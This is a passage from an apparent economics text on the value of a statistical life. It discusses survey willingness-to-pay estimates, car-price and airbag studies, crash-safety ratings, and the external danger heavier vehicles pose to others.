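Andersson Järnberg and colleagues say that health economics studies commonly find a higher willingness to pay to avoid fatal cancer. They also cite a study in which respondents valued pedestrians' safety above car drivers' safety, so the value may vary even among road deaths.

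It is hard to say how much of a cancer premium reflects dread of the disease. Cancer often involves a long illness before death, which should raise what people would pay to avoid it, but they may pay less today if the cancer would develop many years after the exposure that caused it. The EPA Science Advisory Board recommended that the agency keep using a VSL from wage studies as its main estimate for fatal cancers, and test how much the results change with other values.

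Comparing deaths that are equally sudden can reduce this problem. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned three studies of how fear affects the value of safety. According to HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, one of them focused on causes that usually kill instantly or almost instantly, such as road and rail accidents.

### Why the answers vary

One explanation for this is that people have no settled price for safety and construct one when asked. Another is that they have a price but misread small probabilities. A third is that they understand the numbers but respond to something else, such as how much they like the product or whether they think it will work.

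The dots experiment and the student test are the best evidence for misreading, because clearer pictures and better reasoning were both associated with more proportional answers. Misreading doesn't easily explain the Örebro result, because people don't need to understand a tiny probability to see that a fall from 20 accidents to 10 is bigger than a fall from 20 to 18. But each person saw only one size of cut, so they had nothing to compare it with.

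Doubt about the product explains more of the Örebro results. Before anyone mentioned payment, about a third of respondents called the phone apps a bad idea, while 87% approved of personal lights. Respondents may not have believed that an app could halve the risk, or they may have wanted the lights for other reasons.

Doubt about the stated figure can also weaken scope sensitivity. Viscusi has suggested that people combine the figure in the question with their own prior estimate. Suppose someone expects a device to cut her risk by 5 in 100,000 and gives her own estimate and the researcher's equal weight. If the researcher tells her 2 in 100,000, she will believe 3.5, and if he tells her 10, she will believe 7.5. The second stated cut is five times as large as the first, but she will pay only about twice as much for it. This could explain why the Örebro respondents offered no more for a 50%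 cut than for a 10% cut only if they ignored the stated figure almost completely.

The effects of question order suggest that people construct at least part of the price as they answer, and so does the gap between two methods in the 1991 British research. Direct questions about payment gave a value of between £202,288 and £231,874 for preventing a serious injury, while standard gambles gave £58,494. Morrison considers the difference too large to be measurement error.

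No single explanation fits all of the evidence. People seem to have fairly stable views about which safety products they want, but only a vague idea of how much money a given cut in risk is worth to them. That makes surveys more reliable for ranking products than for estimating the value of a statistical life.

### Which repairs have worked

According to Andersson and Svensson, Hammitt and Graham found that using a single question to screen out people who don't understand probability made no difference. A longer test might work better, but the people who passed it might not represent the public.

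Training people to understand small risks has also failed to make the amount they would pay proportional to the reduction in risk. At an EPA workshop, the economist Maureen Cropper described a survey of people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario. They practised adding and removing squares on a grid of 1,000 to show a ten-year risk of death, and then took a comprehension test. More of them agreed to pay for a cut of 5 in 1,000 than for a cut of 1 in 1,000, but they would not pay five times as much for it.

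Studies that ask people how sure they are of their answers have had mixed results. Hammitt and Graham's more confident respondents gave answers closer to what theory predicts, but Andersson and Svensson found that certainty made no difference. In the Örebro survey, confident respondents were willing to pay less, but excluding the others didn't change the main conclusions about which measures people preferred.

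The Örebro researchers also reminded all respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and asked them to consider what they could afford. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis finding that such reminders reduce exaggeration. They can't tell from their own survey how well the reminder worked, because everyone received it, but it clearly didn't make people sensitive to the size of the risk reduction.

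Hammitt therefore recommends some scepticism about a survey-based VSL unless the survey shows that payments were nearly proportional to the cut in risk. Even this check can mislead if researchers look only at the average. Among Andersson and Svensson's students, the average ratio between the two payments was 1.58, close to the ideal of 1.5, but only 14% of the students had a ratio of exactly 1.5. Many of the others were far above or below it, and their errors largely cancelled out.

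## What buyers pay for safer cars

Car buyers pay for safety, but a car's price also covers its size, engine and brand. Economists have to estimate how much of that price is for a lower risk of death, and then how much risk the buyer avoids over years of driving.

### From a car's price to a VSL

The usual method is a hedonic regression, as in the wage studies. A typical version is:

ln(price) = a + b·ln(death risk) + (effects of size, power, reliability and other features) + error

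If safer cars cost more, b is negative. *The Effects of Age and Family Status* (Mount, Schulze and colleagues, 2004) estimated b at −0.069, so a car with a 1% lower risk of death cost 0.069% more than an otherwise similar one.

Suppose a new car costs $20,000 and exposes each occupant to 50 micromorts a year. A version with 1% less risk would cost $13.80 more and spare each occupant half a micromort a year. If the car lasts ten years and the buyer discounts the future at 10% a year, paying $13.80 today is the same as paying about $2.25 a year. That is $4.50 per micromort, or a VSL of $4.5 million.

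Safer cars also tend to use more fuel. In Mount and colleagues' estimates, a 1% cut in risk lowers fuel economy by about 0.026%. For someone who spends $1,000 a year on fuel, this adds 26 cents a year and brings the VSL to $5.0 million. The full calculation is:

VSL = (extra price ÷ D + extra fuel cost per year) / (risk avoided per occupant per year × average number of occupants)

D is the divisor from the VSLY formula, where it spread a VSL over a worker's remaining years. Here, T is the car's years of use. The table changes one assumption at a time.

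| Assumptions | VSL |
|---|---|
| Ten years of use, 14,000 miles a year, 10% discount rate, driver alone | $5.0 million |
| No discounting | $3.3 million |
| Discount rate of 3% | $3.8 million |
| Discount rate of 17% | $6.4 million |
| Five years of use and no resale value | $7.8 million |
| 7,000 miles a year | $9.5 million |
| Average of 1.4 occupants | $3.6 million |

A higher discount rate raises the VSL because the buyer pays now for protection that comes later. Driving fewer miles also raises it, because the same payment buys less protection. Extra occupants lower it, since the payment protects more people. Two researchers with the same regression but different assumptions could therefore report VSLs that differ by a factor of two or three.

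### The first estimates

Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990), in *The Valuation of Risks to Life*, were the first to estimate a VSL from car prices. Using data on 112 models of new 1978 cars, they estimated it at $3.357 million in 1986 dollars. A car's death rate depends on who drives it as well as how well it protects people, so they included drivers' characteristics in the regression.

Mark Dreyfus and Viscusi followed in 1995 with data on the cars that almost 3,000 American households owned in 1988. They estimated the discount rate from the data instead of assuming one. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 17%, which included the interest rate on car loans at the time, and they estimated the VSL at between $2.6 million and $3.7 million. Estimating the discount rate removes one arbitrary choice, but the VSL still depends on which rate in the range is used. In the example above, going from 11% to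 17% would raise the VSL from $5.2 million to $6.4 million.

In both studies, cars that used more fuel seemed to cost more, which is odd because buyers would normally want to spend less on petrol. Mount and colleagues argue that fuel economy doesn't belong in the price regression. Everyone saves the same amount from using one gallon less, so manufacturers choose the most economical design for each combination of safety and power, and buyers have no separate choice to make about fuel economy. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of safety on fuel use in a separate regression and added the cost of the fuel, as in the example.

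Swedish buyers also pay more for safer cars, but the premium is lower than earlier Swedish surveys suggested. This may be because people overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical, or because Swedes already get much of the safety they want from regulation or careful driving.

### Families and older drivers

A family car protects everyone who rides in it. Mount and colleagues assumed that a family buys safety until the cost of a little more safety equals the sum of its members' VSLs, each weighted by the share of the car's miles that the member rides. If a mother is in the car for every mile and her son for half of them, the family should base its spending on her VSL plus half of his.

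The researchers surveyed American households in 2001 to find out who rode in which car, and got complete answers from 479 families with 791 vehicles. The table shows VSLs in millions of dollars.

| Group | Before adjusting for fragility | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in all-adult households | 6.62 | 6.62 |
| Adults living with children | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Children | 3.63 | 4.13 |
| People in older households | 8.44 | 6.07 |

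The adjustment is needed because the same crash is more dangerous for some people than for others. Respondents thought that a 70-year-old was about 39% more likely than an average adult to die in a serious crash, and an eight-year-old about 12% less likely. A safer car removes more risk for the older person, so that person will pay more for it than an average adult with the same VSL.

The method divides a family's spending on safety among its members, so the low value for parents doesn't mean that families skimp. With the unadjusted figures, the mother and son above would together justify spending at a rate of about $5.5 million per expected death, not far below the $6.6 million for an adult who drives alone. Families with children had less than half as much income per person as all-adult households, but income can't explain the gap within this study because its average income elasticities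 were only 0.11 to 0.14, far below those in the wage studies.

*Age, autos, and the value of a statistical life* (O'Brien, 2018) covered people aged 18 to 85, including the retired people whom wage studies miss. O'Brien modelled which cars people chose, using a national travel survey, used-car prices, crash tests and counts of deaths in each make, model and year. As in the motorway experiment, the VSL is the weight people give to risk divided by the weight they give to cost.

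The value of a statistical life ranged from $1.5 million to $19.2 million in 2009 dollars, rising into middle age and then falling. O'Brien puts the estimates from the two early American studies at about $6.6 million and $5.6 million in the same dollars. The pattern by age fits both Viscusi's wage data and models of saving over a lifetime.

The height of the peak is much less certain than the shape. In one of O'Brien's main regressions, the weights on cost for people aged 45–54 and 55–64 were not statistically significant. The weight on cost is the denominator of the VSL, so when it is small and uncertain, the VSL can become enormous. The low values for young people may partly reflect overconfidence. O'Brien had to assume that buyers know how often people of their own age die in each car, but a 20-year-old who overestimates his driving will pay little for safety, however much he values his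 life.

Other car studies don't show such a strong effect of age. Mount and colleagues found only a modest difference between older and younger adults without children, and O'Brien notes that Henrik Andersson found no effect in a study of car prices.

### Airbags and the same car a year later

A regression can't control for features of a car that the researcher hasn't measured. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, reduced this problem by comparing nearly identical used cars with and without airbags. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), a working paper with the same title, describes the method in detail and gives somewhat different estimates.

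Federal rules required every new American car from the 1990 model year to have either a driver's airbag or automatic seat belts. A 1991 law required driver's airbags in all new cars by model year 1996 and passenger airbags by 1997, with an extra year for light trucks. Manufacturers fitted airbags to all cars of a given model and year or to none. A used-car buyer in the late 1990s might therefore find two cars of the same model, built a year apart, with an airbag only in the newer one.

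Across all cars, those with a driver's airbag were 22 percentage points more likely to have antilock brakes and 10 points more likely to have air conditioning. Most such differences disappeared when Rohlfs and colleagues compared only model years close to the change and controlled for the model, although cars with airbags were still more likely to have antilock brakes.

Driver's airbags cut drivers' deaths by about 20 per million vehicles a year, with estimates from 12 to 30. Passenger airbags cut passengers' deaths by only about 4 per million. The researchers also checked whether passengers died less often in cars with a driver's airbag, which would suggest that some other improvement was responsible. They found no such effect when they used a full set of controls.

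Averaged over all the years of data, a model's used price didn't jump when it gained airbags, which would imply a VSL of zero. But the premium fell over time. Extrapolating the trend back from 1993, when the price data begin, implies that a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $7,800 to a car's price in 1991, in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell by an estimated $330 to $1,080 a year and was negative by the early 2000s.

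Rohlfs and colleagues used this decline to estimate what different buyers would pay for an airbag. When few used cars had airbags, only the buyers who wanted them most got them, and the premium reflected what those buyers would pay. As airbags spread, sellers had to attract buyers who valued them less. About half of the vehicles people bought in 1998–99 had a driver's airbag, so the premium in those years should be close to what the median buyer would pay.

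The researchers calculated the VSL by dividing the premium by the risk the airbag would remove over the rest of the car's life. If a car has ten years left, an airbag that removes 20 micromorts a year removes 200 in all. A premium of $2,000 would then mean $10 per micromort, or a VSL of $10 million. The table gives the working paper's ranges for driver's airbags.

| Willingness to pay for an airbag | Premium | VSL |
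|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | $1,881 to $8,117 | $7.9 million to $17.3 million |
| Median | $1,126 to $3,952 | $6.6 million to $13.0 million |
| 25th percentile | −$1,146 to $386 | −$9.6 million to $2.9 million |

The published article gives a narrower range for the median, $9 million to $11 million, but still describes the estimates as imprecise. This range is well above the estimates in the early studies and close to the values that US agencies use.

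The working paper's method may understate the VSL because it doesn't discount future protection. In the example, discounting at 3% would raise the VSL from $10 million to $11.7 million, and discounting at 10% would raise it to $16.3 million.

Resale value also affects what a buyer pays for safety. Someone who paid a $2,000 premium and sold the car three years later, when the premium had fallen to $500, paid $1,500 to avoid 60 micromorts, or $25 per micromort. If she had foreseen the fall, her VSL would have been at least $25 million. Rohlfs and colleagues suggest in a note that such foresight would make their estimates too high, but by this arithmetic they would be too low.

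### Why some buyers put a negative value on airbags

It is more likely that some buyers thought airbags were dangerous than that people had to be paid to become safer, as a negative VSL would imply. In 1996 and 1997 the American press reported that airbags could kill young children and short drivers. In a 1997 survey, 26% of people said their view of airbags had become less favourable over the previous three years, and about 19% said more favourable. Someone who expects an airbag to raise her risk may want a discount for a car that has one, even if she puts a high value on her life.

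This fear was reasonable for some people. A very short driver who sat close to the wheel faced a different trade-off from the average driver, but the researchers had to assume that airbags reduced risk equally for both. Their estimates therefore combine differences in how much people valued safety with differences in how safe they thought airbags were.

The evidence is also weaker for the negative values than for the positive median. Of the working paper's four estimates for driver's airbags at the 25th percentile, three were not statistically significant and the fourth was only marginally significant.

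The method also assumes that demand for airbags stayed the same while supply grew. Polls suggest that demand rose at first. The share of consumers who said they would pay an extra $500 for an airbag went from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992. If the bad publicity then reduced demand after 1996, part of the decline in the premium came from buyers changing their minds, and the spread of VSLs in the table is too wide. The median is less affected than the extremes, but it still depends on what people believed in 1998 and 1999.

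The results for passenger airbags resemble the scope problem in surveys, because buyers didn't pay in proportion to the risk removed even though they were spending real money. They paid about as much for a passenger airbag as for a driver's airbag, although the passenger airbag prevented only about a fifth as many deaths. As a result, the median VSL estimates for passenger airbags range from $15 million to $115 million. Rohlfs and colleagues suggest that buyers relied on gut feeling or wanted to protect family members equally.

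### Careful drivers and uninformed buyers

Careful people may choose safe cars, which would make the cars look safer than they are. Mount and colleagues tried to remove this effect by predicting the death rate in each type of vehicle for the same two occupants driving 14,000 miles a year. In the raw data, minivans and luxury sports cars had similar death rates, at 24.6 and 26.2 on the researchers' scale. After the adjustment, the rates were 5.0 and 25.3. A VSL estimated from car prices therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of this adjustment.

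Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, used another method to test whether careful drivers choose cars rated as safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that American insurers have historically funded, gives a "Top Safety Pick" badge to cars that do well in its crash tests. Two cars can have almost identical measurements but fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, so only one gets the badge. If drivers of the badged car die less often, the difference probably comes from the people who chose it.

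In one version of their model, drivers of badged cars were about 22% less likely to die than drivers of cars with the same measurements but no badge. Some of this difference may still come from the cars, because the badge also depends on crash tests that the researchers left out of the model. But badged cars were also 7% less likely to be in a crash of any severity, as one would expect if their drivers were more careful.

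Mistaking careful driving for a safe car lowers the estimated VSL. Suppose people pay $1,500 more for a car whose drivers face 200 fewer micromorts over its life. Dividing the extra price by the reduction in risk gives a VSL of $7.5 million. If half of the reduction comes from the drivers' own habits, the car removes only 100 micromorts, and the VSL is $15 million. Leaving out other attractive features raises the estimate. If $500 of the $1,500 is for a quieter cabin, the true VSL is a third lower than the $7.5 million estimate.

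The calculation also assumes that buyers know the risk. In 1992, *The New York Times* reported that airbags cut the risk of death in serious accidents by 13%. For an average driver in the airbag study, that would be a reduction of about 14 micromorts a year, compared with the 20 that Rohlfs and colleagues estimated. If buyers believed the newspaper, their VSL was about 40% higher than the study's method implies. The working paper reports much lower VSLs when it uses the 13% figure, but this appears to be an error. Its calculation assumes the airbag removes over 1,000 micromorts during the car's remaining life, which is roughly the driver's entire risk of death over that time.

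### What safety ratings hide

Buyers can now look up crash-test results, but the ratings are too coarse to show most of the differences between cars. The US road-safety regulator gives up to five stars, and Kulisch (2019) reported in *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* that 98% of the vehicles the regulator tested had four or five. The insurers' institute rates each test on a four-point scale, from poor to good, and either awards a car its badge or does not.

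Liu and colleagues combined crash-test measurements with records of drivers' deaths to measure how much information this loses. The average risk to a driver was about 40 micromorts a year in cars without a badge and 32 in cars with one. But the risk varied almost as much among the badged cars. The middle half ranged from about 27 to 34 micromorts a year, and the safest car had a risk of about 22.

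A buyer who sees the same badge on two cars has no reason to pay more for the safer one. A hedonic regression would then suggest that she puts no value on the difference, when she doesn't know about it. At the official $14.20 per micromort, a difference of seven micromorts a year is worth about $100 a year, or roughly $850 over ten years at a 3% discount rate.

Liu and colleagues used monthly American car sales from 2013 to 2017 to estimate how much buyers respond to the safety badge, then simulated showing them a precise score instead. In the simulation, some relatively dangerous cars with a badge lost up to half of their sales, and some safe cars without one gained as much. Deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States once the new purchases had replaced the existing cars. If prices adjusted, making dangerous cars cheaper and safe ones more expensive, deaths fell by 5.2%.

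A badge could achieve part of the gain without a finer scale. The current badge requires a car to pass several separate cut-offs, so one weak result can disqualify a car that is excellent overall. In the simulation, giving a badge to the same share of cars but choosing the safest ones overall cut deaths by 3.8%.

These figures assume that buyers would understand a precise score and value each step on it as much as their response to the badge implies. The evidence on scope sensitivity gives some reason to doubt this. Someone who would pay for a badge might not care much whether a car scores 27 or 34.

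Manufacturers also respond to what the institute measures. In 2012 it began a test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Cars did badly at first, and manufacturers redesigned 97 models. By 2016 three-quarters of those had the top rating. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017. The average score there was 2.3 out of 4, compared with 3.4 on the driver's side, which meant that many people who had paid for a highly rated car had less protection for their passengers than for themselves.

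Car makers might invest less in safety under a precise score, since they would no longer have a cut-off to reach. Liu and colleagues think the drop in investment would have to be large to cancel the score's benefit, but they couldn't estimate it because they lacked data on the cost of designing safer cars.

### Surveys about driver assistance

A survey of what people would pay for automatic braking or lane-keeping doesn't give a VSL unless it also measures how much they think the feature would reduce their risk of death. The airbag polls have this problem. If an airbag removes 20 micromorts a year for 15 years, someone willing to pay $500 for it in 1992, or about $800 in 2010 dollars, has a VSL of at least $2.7 million. If she believed that it removed twice as much risk, the minimum would be only $1.3 million, and the polls can't show which figure is right.

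What buyers will pay for driver assistance is harder to interpret than what they will pay for an airbag, because driver assistance can also prevent minor crashes and make driving less tiring. Suppose a driver would pay $600 for automatic braking on a car she expects to keep for ten years, half of it to avoid repair bills and half to reduce her risk of death. She is paying $6 per micromort if she thinks the system will spare her five micromorts a year, but $15 if she thinks it will spare her two. A survey could separate these motives by stating the reduction in deaths and varying it independently of the other benefits, as the motorway experiment did with deaths, injuries and travel time. Without that, survey answers can help a manufacturer set a price for the feature, but they can't show what buyers would pay to avoid a given risk of death.

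## Heavier cars and the danger they pose to others

An airbag protects a car's occupants without affecting anyone else, but extra weight protects them partly by making a crash worse for the people in the other car. Economists call the danger that one person's choice of vehicle imposes on others an external risk. Car prices can show what buyers pay for their own protection, but not how much harm it causes other people.

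### Why weight protects one car and endangers the other

The force on a car's occupants depends on how much the car's velocity changes in the crash, and how quickly. Suppose two cars, each travelling at 30 miles per hour, hit head-on and lock together. If one weighs 3,000 pounds and the other 5,000, the heavier car pushes the lighter one backwards. The lighter car's velocity changes by 37.5 miles per hour and the heavier car's by 22.5. If the cars weighed the same, each car's velocity would change by 30 miles per hour, whether they weighed 3,000 pounds each or 5,000.

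Large vehicles usually have longer front ends too, which can crumple further before they crush the people inside, as Monfort explains in *Vehicle size and weight*, a guide from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In 2019 IIHS crashed a small Kia into a midsize SUV, and a Toyota minicar into a large Toyota. Both small cars had good ratings in IIHS's standard tests but did badly against the larger vehicles.

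A vehicle's height also adds to the danger it poses to others. Older SUVs and pickups tended to ride up over a car's bonnet in a crash, because their energy-absorbing structures sat above the car's. Tall front ends also hit pedestrians in the torso or head and can throw them forward into the vehicle's path. *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*, in The New York Times, reports that American pedestrian deaths have risen by about 75% since 2009 and examines vehicle size as a possible cause.

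### When buying a heavy car is a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ann and Ben are each choosing between a light car and one that weighs 1,000 pounds more, and that they can crash only into each other. The heavy car costs $300 more a year. It gives its owner protection worth $500 a year and imposes a risk worth $500 a year on the other person. The table shows each person's yearly gain or loss compared with when both drive light cars, with Ann's figure first. The numbers are illustrative.

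| | Ben chooses light | Ben chooses heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses light | $0, $0 | −$500, +$200 |
| Ann chooses heavy | +$200, −$500 | −$300, −$300 |

Ann does better with a heavy car whatever Ben drives. She gains $200 if his car is light, and loses $300 instead of $500 if it is heavy. Ben faces the same payoffs, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both buy heavy cars and end up $300 a year worse off than if they had both bought light ones.

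Let b be the value of the extra protection to the owner, c the extra cost of the car and h the harm to the other person. A buyer gains from choosing heavy if b is greater than c, and both lose when both do it if b is less than c + h. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

c < b < c + h

If the heavy car cost $600 more a year, nobody would buy it for safety. If it did only $100 of harm, both people would be $100 better off with heavy cars. They would also be $100 better off if each got $400 worth of use from the extra space, though each would still endanger the other.

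White (2002), in *The “Arms Race” on American Roads*, gives an example in which heavier vehicles eventually make everyone safer. A town has 1,000 vehicles and ten crashes a year. A crash costs $10 between two heavy vehicles, $15 between two light ones and $25 between one of each. The total, which excludes the price of the vehicles, is $150 a year if every vehicle is light, peaks at $190 when 40% are heavy, and falls to $100 when all of them are.

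The $300 in Ann and Ben's game is close to the cost of the extra fuel alone for a heavier car. *Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) estimates that an extra 1,000 pounds cuts fuel economy by about 4.5 miles per gallon. A car that gets 20.5 miles per gallon instead of 25 burns about 97 more gallons over 11,000 miles, which costs $290 at $3 a gallon.

### Measuring the danger to others

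White used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999. She compared how often people in cars died when the other vehicle was a car and when it was something larger, adjusting for speeding, road type, seat belt use and the drivers' ages. She also studied single-vehicle crashes and those involving pedestrians or cyclists. The data included each vehicle's type but not its weight.

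White (2004) found that for every million light trucks (SUVs, pickups and vans) that replace cars, another 34 to 93 people outside the trucks die each year. For each fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involve other people.

That ratio is less certain than the direction of the effect. The 2002 draft put it at 2.6 for pickups and vans and 0.44 for SUVs, which would mean that SUVs prevented more fatal crashes than they caused. But the SUV figure appears to rest on a mistake. The calculation uses 4.2 million SUV crashes a year, while a footnote in the same draft gives 580,000. With the smaller number, the ratio would be about 3.5.

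Anderson and Auffhammer took police reports from eight states and used vehicle identification numbers to look up each car's weight. Their main regression covered 2.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle crashes and compared crashes in the same city, controlling for the weather, the road, and the drivers' age and sex. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 0.11 percentage points, or 47% of the average risk. Being hit by a light truck added another 0.09 points at the same weight, though aggressive drivers may explain part of that.

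Aggressive drivers could also explain the effect of weight, if they tend to choose heavy vehicles. Anderson and Auffhammer made three checks:

- In crashes between vehicles within 200 pounds of each other, an extra 1,000 pounds on both changed the risk of death by a statistically insignificant −2%. If the drivers were the cause, crashes between two heavy vehicles should have been much deadlier.
- When they compared heavier and lighter versions of the same model, the effect was 58%.
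- When they used only the weight of the striking vehicle's occupants, at 164 pounds each, it was 46%.

This is strong evidence that weight itself kills people in the other vehicle. In the published version, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) put the increase at 40–50%. The equal-weight crashes also suggest that two heavy cars are about as dangerous to each other as two light ones, as in Ann and Ben's game. If so, as Anderson and Auffhammer point out, the main cost of everyone buying heavier cars is the money they spend on the cars and fuel, not extra deaths.

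In *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice* (2009; journal version 2012), Li asked how much of the demand for light trucks comes from this race for protection. He put estimates of crash safety into a model of American vehicle sales from 1999 to 2006. Over its lifetime, a light truck imposed an extra risk of death and serious injury on others, valued at $2,444 in 2006 dollars.

Li then simulated a purchase tax of that amount. In 2006 it would have cut sales of new light trucks by 12.3% and raised car sales by 8.8%, according to *Vehicular Brinksmanship*, his summary in Resources. It would have prevented the equivalent of 204 deaths, counting 20 incapacitating injuries as one death. Most buyers in the model would have chosen a light truck anyway, so many of them were probably not in a prisoner's dilemma.

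### What one heavier car costs other people

The external cost of an extra 1,000 pounds is the added chance of a death per crash, multiplied by the chance of a crash and the VSL. Anderson and Auffhammer put a vehicle's chance of being in a multi-vehicle crash at 3.65% a year. With the current US VSL of $14.2 million, the cost is:

0.0011 × 0.0365 × $14.2 million ≈ $570 a year

That is a risk of 40 micromorts a year to other people, about the same as the average driver's own risk in the cars without a safety badge that Liu and colleagues studied.

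Newer data give a much lower figure. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) studied two-car crashes in Texas involving vehicles from model years 2015 to 2019. An extra 1,000 pounds on the other vehicle raised the chance of a death by 0.034 percentage points, or 31%. At the paper's crash rate of 3.1% a year, the external cost is about $150 a year.

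The two percentages are closer than the dollar amounts because the average crash in the Texas data was less deadly to begin with. The $150 figure may be too low because people still travel in older cars, which protect their occupants less well than newer ones. Over ten years at a 3% discount rate, the range is roughly $1,300 to $4,900 per car. The range excludes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and is based on the assumption that heavy vehicles don't crash more often, though some evidence suggests they do.

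Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on which estimate is right. In Anderson and Auffhammer's data, 1,000 extra pounds gave a vehicle's own occupants protection worth about $520 a year at the current VSL, more than the $300 cost in the game. In the Texas data, the protection was worth about $140, so safety alone wouldn't justify buying the heavier vehicle.

### Should safety ratings count weight?

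In Ann and Ben's game, Ann gains $200 by switching to a heavy car whatever Ben drives. If Ben chooses a heavy car, he harms her but gives her no more reason to choose one herself. In a true arms race, the benefit of extra weight grows as other cars get heavier. Duong and Scott estimated how strong this feedback would be if safety ratings took weight into account.

Current crash-test ratings don't show how well a car would protect its occupants in a collision with a heavier one. In the main frontal tests, the car hits a fixed barrier, which imitates a crash with a car of the same weight. The US road-safety regulator tells buyers to compare overall scores only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. A small car and a large pickup can therefore have equally good ratings even though the small car's driver would be in much more danger if the two collided.

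Duong and Scott first estimated how buyers respond to the IIHS "Top Safety Pick" badge, using new-vehicle registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019. The institute changes its criteria for the badge almost every year, so two cars with the same test results could get different awards in different years. In 2018, for example, a car needed at least an "acceptable" headlight rating, which it hadn't needed in 2017. With test results held fixed, the badge raised a model's sales by about 11%, although some of this increase may come from advertising.

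The badge cut the chance of a death in a two-car crash by about 0.018 percentage points, and an extra 1,000 pounds of weight protected people about 1.9 times as well. (The paper's text gives the badge's effect as a 160% reduction in risk, which is impossible, but its regression results imply about 17%.) If buyers responded to weight in the ratings as they do to the badge, an extra 1,000 pounds would raise a model's sales by about 21%.

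In Duong and Scott's model of crashes, a car's weight protects its occupants more when other vehicles are heavier, so under a rating that counted weight, extra pounds would raise a car's score more as the fleet got heavier. They predict that if the average vehicle on the road gained 100 pounds, buyers would choose cars about 7 pounds heavier.

This feedback is weak, since the extra 7 pounds would lead to only another half a pound, and so on, for a total of about 107.5 pounds. The result is imprecise because the estimate behind it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It also describes a hypothetical rating rather than anything buyers have done. Buyers who already worry about large vehicles may respond more strongly without any change in the ratings.

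Duong and Scott nevertheless conclude that the new ratings would make the average vehicle nearly 300 pounds heavier. They get this figure by applying the feedback to a car's whole weight rather than to the change in weight. Their own method of converting preferences into pounds gives a direct effect of about 130 pounds, and the feedback adds about 10 more.

They put the cost to other drivers at about $213 million a year, or roughly $14 for each new vehicle. Even if that estimate is too high, there is a good case for leaving weight out of the ratings, because much of the protection it gives one driver comes from increasing the danger to another. But a buyer who wants to know her own risk has to check the car's weight as well as its rating.

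### Newer designs and very heavy vehicles

Much of the older evidence comes from vehicles that were more dangerous to others than today's. Under a voluntary agreement, manufacturers began in 2009 to lower the energy-absorbing structures of SUVs and pickups to line up with those of cars. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025) examines crashes between vehicles one to four years old. In 2011–16, SUVs over 5,000 pounds were 90% more likely than cars to kill someone in a car they hit, but in 2017–22 they were only 20% more likely. Pickups improved less, from 150% more likely than cars to 90% more likely.

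Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, the source of these figures, also found that the protection that extra weight provides levels off at about 4,000 pounds, the average in the sample. The table shows how another 500 pounds changes driver deaths per million vehicles a year, which is the same as micromorts per vehicle a year.

| Vehicle | Change for its own driver | Change for drivers of cars it hits |
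|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | −17 | Less than +1 |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | −13 | +1 |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | Less than +1 | +2 |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 fewer | +7 |

At $14.20 per micromort, 500 extra pounds on a light car are worth about $240 a year to its driver and cost other car drivers less than $14. If the weight costs $150 a year, half as much as 1,000 pounds in the game, two buyers who both choose it are better off. On a heavy pickup, the same 500 pounds are worth less than $14 to the driver and cost other car drivers about $100. An informed buyer wouldn't pay for that extra weight for safety, but might want it for towing. Other buyers might choose it because they wrongly believe that bigger is always safer.

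These rates are weaker evidence about cause and effect than Anderson and Auffhammer's, because people who buy small cars may drive differently from people who buy large ones. The levelling-off point may also move, since Monfort says 4,000 pounds matters only because it is the average. If the average rises, drivers may need more weight to get the same protection.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether weight has become less dangerous to others. *The Economist* found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the chance of death by 66%, as Link (2024) reports in *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger*.

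### Liability, taxes and design rules

In principle, the law could make drivers pay for the danger, but in most crashes they are liable only if they were negligent. Someone who drives a heavy pickup carefully therefore owes nothing for the extra harm its weight does. White suggests a stricter standard for heavy vehicles, such as requiring their drivers to stay 10 miles per hour below the speed limit to avoid liability. Even drivers who are liable can rarely pay. In 2010, 44 states set the minimum insurance at $25,000 or less for each person injured, a tiny fraction of the VSL. Other proposals would make manufacturers liable or have insurers charge light trucks more per mile.

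A tax could charge drivers for the risk they pose to others before any crash happens. If each extra 1,000 pounds costs others $570 a year and the vehicle is driven 11,000 miles, the right rate would be about 5 cents a mile for each extra 1,000 pounds. If the cost is $150, the rate would be about 1.4 cents. A petrol tax would be easier to collect and would fall more heavily on large vehicles, because they use more fuel. Anderson and Auffhammer's published estimate of the total external cost of crashes, $136 billion a year, is equivalent to $0.97 a gallon. But a petrol tax charges too little for heavy vehicles that are fuel-efficient, and nothing for electric cars, whose batteries can make them very heavy.

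Anderson and Auffhammer found that each extra pound was about equally dangerous whatever the vehicle's weight, which supports a tax on every pound. If the newer IIHS figures are right, it would be better to tax only weight above the average, because a tax on every pound would discourage people in the smallest cars from buying heavier ones that would protect them and add very little risk for others. Government research that Monfort cites also supports this. Taking 100 pounds off every vehicle would increase deaths in crashes involving the lightest cars by 1.6%, while taking weight off only the heaviest vehicles would not increase deaths.

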